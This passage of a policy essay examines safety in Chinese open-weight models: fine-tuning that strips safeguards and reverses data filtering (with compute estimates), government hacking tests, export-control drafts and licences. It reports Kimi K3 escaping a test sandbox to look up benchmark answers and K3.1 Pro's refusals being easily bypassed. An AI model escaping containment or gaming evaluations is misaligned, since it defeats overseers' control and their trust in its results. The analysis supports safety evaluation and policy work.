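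Downloaded weights include the effects of refusal training, but users can remove them with a little fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety methods applied after the main training run have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. Even methods designed to resist tampering fail within several hundred steps. One explanation, from earlier research quoted in the paper, is that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has, so a little more fine-tuning revives them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), every technical safeguard in an open model resists only some degree of tampering, so the practical question is how much work it takes to undo one.

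Data filtering is more robust. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They flagged about 8% of the documents with a keyword list, and in one version used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

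The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training methods withstood. But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt.

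### What it costs to relearn filtered knowledge

Other experiments make filtering look much weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, trained models of up to about a billion parameters, and counted how many tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to match an unfiltered one. They also tried three stronger methods. The first removed individual medical words and phrases, and the second made the filtered model unlearn medicine after training. The third, called DETER, interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

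| Method | Tokens to catch up, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens to catch up, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering and then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering and DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

The billion-parameter model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 100,000 tokens is a tiny amount of extra training. DETER raised the amount an attacker needed twentyfold, but that was still only about 0.01% of the original training text.

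O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 3,000 times as many tokens as that billion-parameter model, probably because the researchers measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether it could answer specialist questions. A model might learn a field's vocabulary and style long before its facts. The models also differed in size and subject, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many tokens it takes to undo filtering in general.

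Filtering can make a large model perform very poorly on the filtered subject and still be easy to reverse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures the loss by how little computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on that subject. If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of computing power predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 10, the loss on medicine is 99%. The paper finds that this loss grows as models get bigger. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to reverse document filtering stayed roughly flat as the models grew.

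Protein models, which learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text, show the same weakness. Developers may want to keep knowledge of viruses out of them, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored the filtered ability. The two smallest models recovered with less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (4 × 10^16 calculations), which a consumer graphics card doing 30 trillion calculations a second would finish in about 22 minutes. Recovering performance on viral proteins made the models worse at other proteins.

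Nobody has published such a measurement for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues' models. Computing power would probably not be the main obstacle. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per active parameter per token. With K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters, training on 300 million tokens would take

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 calculations.

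One chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 calculations a second would need about a week, and 70 of them would need two and a half hours. The engineering would be harder, since few groups know how to fine-tune a model this large. That stops most amateurs but probably not a well-funded criminal group or a state.

### What government testers found in Kimi K3

Britain's AISI and the American testing centre CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. The assessment, which covers two tasks, was therefore one of the few outside tests that could have influenced a Chinese developer's decision to publish.

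ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws, all from after 2023. Partial progress includes reproducing a crash or gaining the ability to read and write memory. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target.

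The other task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated break-in to a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, and with the leading US models. The decimals come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
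|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was clearly behind, but it did complete one full network attack, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones in some respects, because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure that a route through existed.

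According to UK AISI and CAISI, K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting" to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The testers switched off the American companies' server-side safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The gap between K3 and the American models is therefore narrower for a criminal than it appears in the tests, because anyone could have got K3's help with hacking without switching anything off.

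The assessment was also preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the testers to some of their usual tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wide margin of error. The weights weren't public yet, so the testers presumably couldn't fine-tune the model for hacking, as a criminal could a week later. AISI planned to run the fuller tests it had given GLM-5.2 once K3's weights were out.

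The security company Irregular later ran K3 on its own servers for *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, partly because K3 recovered better from failed approaches. But neither model's search for new vulnerabilities led to a confirmed security impact.

### The sandbox escape

On 7 August, eleven days after the weights came out, the US security firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The sandbox came from AISI, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Constantin adds that K3 broke out to look up a benchmark's answers online.

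Frontier Security's founder said that K3 lacked guardrails and called it "a very good hacking model". The escape is weak evidence for the second claim, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also recently escaped test environments. Some of those models then hacked outside organisations, which K3 did not try to do. K3 differs because Moonshot can't correct the behaviour in copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who runs K3 as an agent has to contain it themselves.

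The escape also casts some doubt on benchmark scores. If K3 will leave a test environment to find the answers, testers have to check that it solved the tasks it appears to have solved.

### What Moonshot cut from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is K3 with a great deal of extra training after the main run. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, and it covered hundreds of kinds of work.

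As this training scaled up, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage after the main run when developers train the model on selected text and code, and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. Moonshot removed the security material from both before the open release and kept ordinary coding tasks.

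Moonshot then compared the released K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual defences switched on. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81.0%, still more than twice K3's 33.3%.

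Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. On 9 November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model refused almost all direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its refusals were easy to get around.

Few developers publish a comparison like Moonshot's, and the company deserves credit for that, but the result is modest. Maier points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

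### What the in-house test can't show

The test may be too small to measure the cut accurately. All four scores that Moonshot published, including one for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. A 21-task test is the smallest that could produce these scores, but the actual test may have been larger.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
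| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If the test had 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro completed two fewer of them because of the cuts, and a repeat run could easily give a different gap. The improvement over K3 is too large to be due to chance.

The scores also don't show how K3.1 Pro would do on ExploitBench. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 tasks set by UK AISI and CAISI, so Moonshot's test seems easier. K3.1 Pro's 81% is therefore not comparable with the American models' 76.2%.

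The test also doesn't measure how long the cuts last, because Moonshot tested the model as released, without retraining it on the missing material. There is reason to expect the cuts to be less durable than the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, where the filtered models never saw the removed documents. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so Moonshot's cuts presumably came too late to remove what K3 had learned about hacking in its main training run.

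Filtering may also be poorly suited to hacking. Glarou and Jaggi describe it as a method for knowledge-intensive fields, such as medicine, where a model needs particular facts. Writing exploits takes facts too, but also a general ability to read code, plan and fix mistakes. Moonshot kept the training that builds those skills because customers pay for them. That probably explains why the filtering made so little difference.

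Now that the weights are public, outsiders could run better tests. Developers' terms can hinder such tests of other models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that some major open-weight developers impose legal or technical obstacles on researchers who test their safeguards in good faith.

### Whether Moonshot's rule is a withholding condition

Moonshot also aims not to publish future weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Though loose, this is a condition for withholding weights, which the Alliance pledge does not contain.

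Moonshot only "aims" to follow the rule, which covers no danger other than hacking and does not specify a test or who decides. It is also unclear which models count as the frontier. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. If models like that count, Moonshot could publish the weights of a model better at hacking than any the public can use and still keep its promise. Either way, the limit rises whenever a closed rival's models get better at hacking.

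Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro met the rule because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is plausible, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by about six months in October.

But the comparison uses the released model, and the version without the cuts is a better guide to what a determined attacker could restore. If that version was also behind the closed models, the rule didn't require any cuts, so Moonshot did more than it had promised. If it was ahead, anyone who retrained K3.1 Pro on the missing material could push it past the limit. Attackers might fail because they don't have Moonshot's training tasks, but the rule doesn't account for the possibility that they succeed.

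Another way to judge the cuts is by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was already public when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, and it scored slightly higher on Moonshot's test than the released K3.1 Pro. By this measure, K3.1 Pro gave hackers nothing they couldn't already download, whereas the version without the cuts would have been the strongest open model on the test. The argument is fragile, because only one task separates the two models if the test had 21.

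*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also bases precautions on how a model compares with closed ones, but it has three tiers. A model ahead of the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continued monitoring. A model on par with the frontier should go through standard evaluations, and one well below it needs only lighter checks. Moonshot's rule applies only at the top tier. The framework also calls for new tests after any material change to a model's post-training, a requirement that would cover K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot did test that model, at least for hacking.

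The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody reviews. Open models do help defenders find flaws, but Moonshot's test measures the exploitation of flaws that are already public, a skill that is also very useful to attackers who want to strike before victims install the fix.

### How OpenAI tested its own open model

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden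 piece of text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. One was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the level OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" in biological and chemical risk or in hacking. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not, even with OpenAI's own training tools. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level.

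OpenAI also examined whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' abilities in biology, and say the results contributed to the decision to publish.

| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Moonshot, K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested for misuse | Fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible | With and without the cuts to training data |
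| Dangers the published tests covered | Biology and hacking | Hacking |
| Limit | A fixed "High" level | The absolute frontier |
| Who reviewed the result | An internal committee | No reviewer named |

OpenAI's method fits open weights better, because it tests the model an attacker could make and compares it with a level that doesn't move when competitors improve. But OpenAI judged its own work, and its researchers could only try attacks they knew about in 2025.

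Moonshot could have used a version of this method. It already had a more dangerous K3.1 Pro, the version without the cuts, and could have trained it further on exploit writing and compared the result with the closed models. But Moonshot had more to lose from a bad result than OpenAI, which was publishing a model weaker than o3, a closed model it already sold. K3.1 Pro was Moonshot's flagship, and Moonshot had promised the weights on the day it launched the model.

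## Whether the Chinese state would stop a dangerous release

The Chinese government can legally stop a company from publishing a model's weights, because it can ban the export of any technology on an official list or require a licence for it. In October 2026 it proposed adding the most powerful AI models to that list. But under the proposal, a company would automatically get a licence to publish such a model, and officials have not said that anyone must test the model for dangerous abilities first.

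### How the export catalogue works

The list is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Ministry of Commerce maintains with the Ministry of Science and Technology under China's Foreign Trade Law. In a published interview on 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the ministries had revised the list several times since 2001, adding some technologies and dropping others.

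Companies may not export a prohibited technology. They may export a restricted one if the authorities grant them a licence. For some restricted exports, a company can get a licence automatically by filing, without a case-by-case decision. The spokesperson said this would "basically" let companies export as soon as they file.

Exporting a technology is different from selling a product made with it. The spokesperson said the core question is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a customer in Frankfurt uses a Chinese model through an API, the weights stay with the developer, so no technology moves. If the developer installs the model on the customer's own servers, the technology moves to another country.

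Licences are easier to enforce for machinery than for files. The spokesperson said exporters of solar technology must show a licence to complete formalities with banks, tax offices and customs. Uploading a free file to Hugging Face doesn't involve banks or customs, so the government would have to rely on companies to declare their releases. That may be enough for the big developers, which are based in China and announce every release.

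### The draft and the duty already in force

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which contains both a proposal and an order. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The ministries invited comments on it until 15 November.

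The order took effect the same day and will last until the revised catalogue replaces it. A company must register on a government website before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way.

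| | Proposed catalogue | Registration duty |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft | In force since 16 October |
| What a company must do | Get a licence for a restricted technology and keep a prohibited one in China | Register before exporting |
| Whether officials can refuse | Yes, except where the licence is automatic | The announcement gives them no such power |

Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. When they register, they mainly have to state the exporter and recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These requirements suit the sale of a patent to a named buyer, but a developer that uploads weights has no single recipient, no destination country and no price. The ministries don't mention safety test results among the main things a company must report.

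Publishing weights probably counts as licensing a technology for use abroad, since a published model comes with a licence that people in any country can rely on. This isn't explicit in the announcement.

As of 6 December, three weeks after the comment period ended, the ministries did not appear to have published a final catalogue. So the draft list already determines which exports companies must register, but nobody yet needs a licence under it. Chinese developers have kept publishing models. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was on Hugging Face by 5 November, and Tencent published Hy4 on 20 November.

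### Three tests for a restricted model

The draft contains three tests for large models, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets them out. A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of them:

- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, meaning individual calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank in the global top ten.

The ministries also want to prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Both are official categories for data that affects national security, and core data is the more sensitive.

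The parameter test is the easiest to apply, because developers usually announce the number. But it counts every parameter, including those that are idle at any given step. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. Suppose its main training run covered 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token, that run took

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 × 10^6 = 1.9 × 10^25 calculations,

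or about a fifth of the computing threshold. Moonshot would need to train on roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 this way, although the extra training after the main run would count for something. A model like K3.1 Pro can therefore be well over the limit for size and under the limit for computing power.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. A model's rank depends on who does the ranking and falls whenever competitors release something better. A developer that publishes weights on launch day, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, would have to guess its model's rank before any outsider had tested it.

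In Announcement No. 48, the ministries exempt technology that has already become public through open-sourcing or academic papers. 荣 applies the tests and this exemption to four models.

| Model | Parameters | Threshold met | Weights public? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Global top ten | Yes | Exempt |
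| Baidu ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | No | Restricted |

Of these four models, the draft would restrict only ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu kept closed although it had published the weights of the Ernie 4.5 family.

### Kimi K3 and a successor

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is over the size limit, so its technology would be restricted. But Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which makes them exempt, so neither Moonshot nor anyone who copies K3 has to do anything about the model.

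The exemption is sensible, since the government could not get the weights back and Moonshot could not switch K3 off, even if both Beijing and Washington asked it to. By contrast, Anthropic could switch off its Fable and Mythos models when the US government ordered it in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from them, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The US government later lifted the controls on Fable.

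If Moonshot had a new, unpublished model, also with 2.8 trillion parameters, the draft's requirements would depend on how the model left China.

| What Moonshot does with the new model | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API or app | No export licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | An ordinary licence, which officials can refuse |
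| Publishes the weights for everyone | An automatic licence |

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that future open releases would qualify for the automatic licence. Officials could therefore stop Moonshot from installing the model for one bank in Frankfurt, but would normally let it publish the model for anyone to download, including that bank. This makes sense if the government wants to stop a foreign company from privately acquiring technology that Chinese companies can't get, while still encouraging open release. The policy is poorly suited to preventing misuse, because a bank is much less likely to misuse a model than some of the people who would download it.

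A company can also benefit from the exemption by breaking the rules. If Moonshot published the new model without filing, officials could punish the company, but the weights would already be public.

A few releases might not qualify for an automatic licence. If Moonshot had trained the model on core data, exporting it would be illegal. The prohibition more relevant to safety covers AI-driven technology that generates malicious code and changes its form, which helps malware avoid detection. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious organisations obtained it.

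It is unclear whether this prohibition would cover a general-purpose model that can also write malware. The wording fits a purpose-built hacking tool better than a model that mostly writes office documents and web pages. A broad reading would stop Chinese companies from publishing almost any strong coding model, which is hard to reconcile with the automatic licence. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which turned out to be able to write working attacks on Firefox, could be downloaded while the proposal was open for comment. There is no sign that officials objected.

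### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The only public evidence of how the registration duty works in practice comes from *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It reported in late October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and had completed open releases and licensing abroad.

Stan translated this as saying that the companies had "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights, and its headline said they had been "cleared". The Chinese wording is only that they completed the formalities and then went ahead, which fits a duty to register better than a system of approval.

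The post doesn't name the models. MiniMax published M3.1 Flash on 23 October, so that may have been one of them. It has 428 billion parameters, well below the size limit, but it could have been on the list for another reason, or MiniMax may have registered it as a precaution. Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked for comment. Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that officials accept registrations quickly. Neither company is known to have registered a model that raised concerns.

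### How a proposal to limit downloads became an automatic licence

荣 traces the export controls partly to Manus, a Chinese-made AI agent. The company behind it moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and blocked the deal in April 2026. In August, Manus said it would stay independent. The episode shows that the government will stop a transfer it dislikes, even after a company has moved abroad. But the dispute was over ownership, and nobody seems to have argued that Manus was dangerous.

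According to 玉渊谭天, officials began preparing the new list in the first half of 2026. Around June, the Ministry of Commerce met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the meetings told Reuters participants had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some the companies had not yet released. Two of them said this covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could invest in AI startups.

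Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese software. This worry is different from concern about the misuse of Chinese models, but it would give the government a reason to want strong models of its own, and perhaps to keep those models within China.

In July, the Financial Times reported a more specific idea. According to OODA Loop's summary of the article, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the ministry had discussed limiting foreign users' ability to download weights while still letting them use the models as a service. That would have stopped most open releases in their current form, since Hugging Face serves users worldwide.

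The October draft leaves out the limit on downloads. Customers abroad can still use the models as a service and download the weights once a developer has filed. Lobbying probably helped remove the limit. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told the state-affiliated account 玉渊谭天 that the AI items had kept changing since a first draft some months earlier, and that the final text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The account has reason to present the process as responsive, but the change between July and October fits what the lawyers said.

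Companies did not wait for the outcome. Alibaba had attended the meetings and still published Qwen3.8-Max's weights in August, as Lv reported.

### Scholars' proposals for tiers

Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter systems. According to Cheung and Wang's summary, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at the May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with regulators. Frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would publish it only within tight limits.

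Other supporters of tiers include Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model law on AI, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Huang Li's proposed ban on publishing dangerous models would work as a "negative list", so developers could publish anything not on it.

| | Chen's proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | Filing | No requirement |
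| Frontier models | Export controls and security assessment before release | Automatic licence |
| Models bearing on national security | Generally no open release | Ban for core data, malware generation and some sensitive uses |

The draft has levels, as Chen's system does, but it lacks the most important part for this question, an assessment of frontier models before their developers can publish them. Under the automatic licence, nobody has to examine the model. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that Beijing was converging on tiered governance in which frontier models would face security review. So far they have been right about the tiers but not about the review.

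### Whether the draft targets danger or strategic value

Webster and Alex He disagreed about whether China would eventually restrict its models because they were dangerous or because they were valuable. The draft includes both kinds of reason.

| Proposed AI item | Treatment | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven malware generation | Prohibited | Misuse |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted | Misuse |
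| Models trained on core data | Prohibited | Leaks of sensitive information |
| High-performing agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited | Leaks of sensitive information |
| Models over the size, computing or ranking threshold | Restricted | Loss of valuable technology |
| Advanced AI chip design and links for clusters of 10,000 or more chips | Restricted | Loss of valuable technology |

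The spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for the AI items and said the government wanted to keep AI under human control. Official commentary has emphasized competition more. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say the update is necessary to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. 荣 calls the listed technologies "national core assets". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the list as Beijing's latest move to keep hold of tools it considers vital in its competition with Washington.

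The spokesperson's account of how technologies leave the catalogue supports the second reading. The ministries will remove items that are no longer advanced, so an old technology would come off the list even if it were still dangerous, and a harmless one could stay on it because it is new.

The thresholds for large models are also a poor measure of danger. In late October, K3.1 Pro was well ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on Artificial Analysis' index, so it was much more likely to be in the global top ten. But V4.1 Flash did about as well on Moonshot's test of writing exploits. A regulator who looked only at general rankings would have worried about K3.1 Pro and ignored V4.1 Flash.

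The thresholds for AI agents come closer to identifying dangerous technology. Agent technology is restricted if it can break a job into at least 20 steps with high accuracy, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools. An attack on a company network also takes many steps, and the simulated attack that UK AISI and CAISI gave to Kimi K3 had 32. But an agent that books travel or reconciles accounts could meet the same thresholds, so they don't separate dangerous agents from useful ones either. Agent technology would also qualify for an automatic licence if its developer published it.

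### Whether officials would notice and act

玉渊谭天 makes an argument that could support stricter rules. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for safety doesn't, so research institutes and government departments can check models themselves. Britain and the United States showed this by testing K3 before its weights came out, and China could do the same through its own testing bodies, such as CAICT. But the post makes this argument to show that China can write precise rules, and doesn't suggest that officials should test models before release.

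The best evidence that officials are paying little attention to misuse comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin, who attended the July conference, that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and that biological, chemical and similar misuse received comparatively little attention. Graylin thought that proposals to prevent criminals from using AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks had a better chance in Beijing than proposals about loss of control. The October draft fits that judgement, since it bans exports of malware-generation technology and of some technology for handling pathogens.

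At the same conference, leaders of Chinese labs said the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and they described Alibaba's decision to hold back some models as a business matter. Their account seems to conflict with the press reports about limits on downloads. Graylin offers three explanations: the labs had not yet been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction under discussion was narrower than a general move to closed models.

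The first is hard to believe for Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, because Reuters' sources placed all three at the meetings. The October draft supports the third, although it doesn't rule out disagreement earlier in the year. Lab leaders also had reason to sound relaxed when talking to American visitors, because they want foreign customers, who might not build on a model family that Beijing could cut off.

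A senior Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that few people could run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the one actor that could, the United States, already has stronger models. This is a fair point about states but a much weaker one about criminals, who can rent a model by the token from a host and can do harm without threatening a country. The engineer is also not a neutral judge, because Z.ai earns its reputation by publishing weights.

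The government has ways to stop a release that don't depend on the catalogue. Officials can summon a company's executives, as they did in the summer, or act as shareholders. Graylin reports that the state now owns part of DeepSeek and that central and local governments are seeking stakes in startups. A quiet request from a ministry might be enough to keep a model closed, and outsiders might never learn of it. But officials would first need to know about the danger, and at present that would mostly depend on the developer telling them or on someone else testing the model in time.

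### Whether domestic rules cover a bare upload

China regulates AI services at home more strictly than exports of AI. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer it to the public in China. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. DeepSeek has to comply for its chatbot, but publishing model weights isn't in itself a service to the Chinese public. A company in China that builds a public app on those weights would have to file its own service.

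Regulators do oversee models that run locally if a company offers them as a product. The law firm Merits & Tree's AI bulletin for July 2026 reports that the regulator had announced completed filings for seven generative AI services that run on phones. It also reports that a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information. The government can clearly enforce its rules against services when it wants to. But the filing system was built mainly to control content, and a model that refuses every politically sensitive question could still write working exploits.

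The two systems leave a gap, because a company that uploads weights without launching a service falls outside the domestic rules and would get an automatic licence under the export rules. A general AI law could close this gap. According to Merits & Tree, the state planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on one, but it is unclear whether the law would cover the release of weights.

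### Forecasts of a crackdown

Several observers expected tougher rules than the ministries proposed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a model as capable as Kimi K3 to be open. In *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written while the talks were still private, Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised readers to stop assuming that every future model would be open.

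That advice still seems right after the October draft. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so. The registration system gives officials a record of planned exports. To use it to slow or stop releases, the ministries would only have to withdraw the automatic licence for open releases or move the largest models from the restricted part of the catalogue to the prohibited part. The spokesperson said the ministries would keep adjusting the list.

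Such a change would hurt China's interests. Graylin reports that selling access to models abroad has become the main source of growth for Chinese labs, since customers at home pay little for text models. China has also promised easier access to technology for members of WAICO, the cooperation organisation it launched in July. Officials would probably need a strong reason to accept that harm. A cyberattack that used a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals or banks might be enough, but a warning from a foreign testing group probably would not, judging by how little changed after GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks.

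MiniMax's M4 will be an early test. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, which is over the size threshold, and the company is delaying the weights because of concerns about its code-breaking ability. If the catalogue were already in force, MiniMax could file for a licence and publish M4 the same day. The only known obstacle is the company's own tests, and MiniMax will decide whether M4 has passed.

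## How the licences on Chinese models became more permissive

Once a developer has published a model, the licence is its only legal control over people who download the weights. The first Chinese open models had custom licences, one of which listed banned uses. In 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba switched to standard licences that allow almost anything. Since mid-2026 Moonshot and Alibaba have put limits back on their largest models, mainly to collect money from companies that sell access to them.

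### The early custom licences

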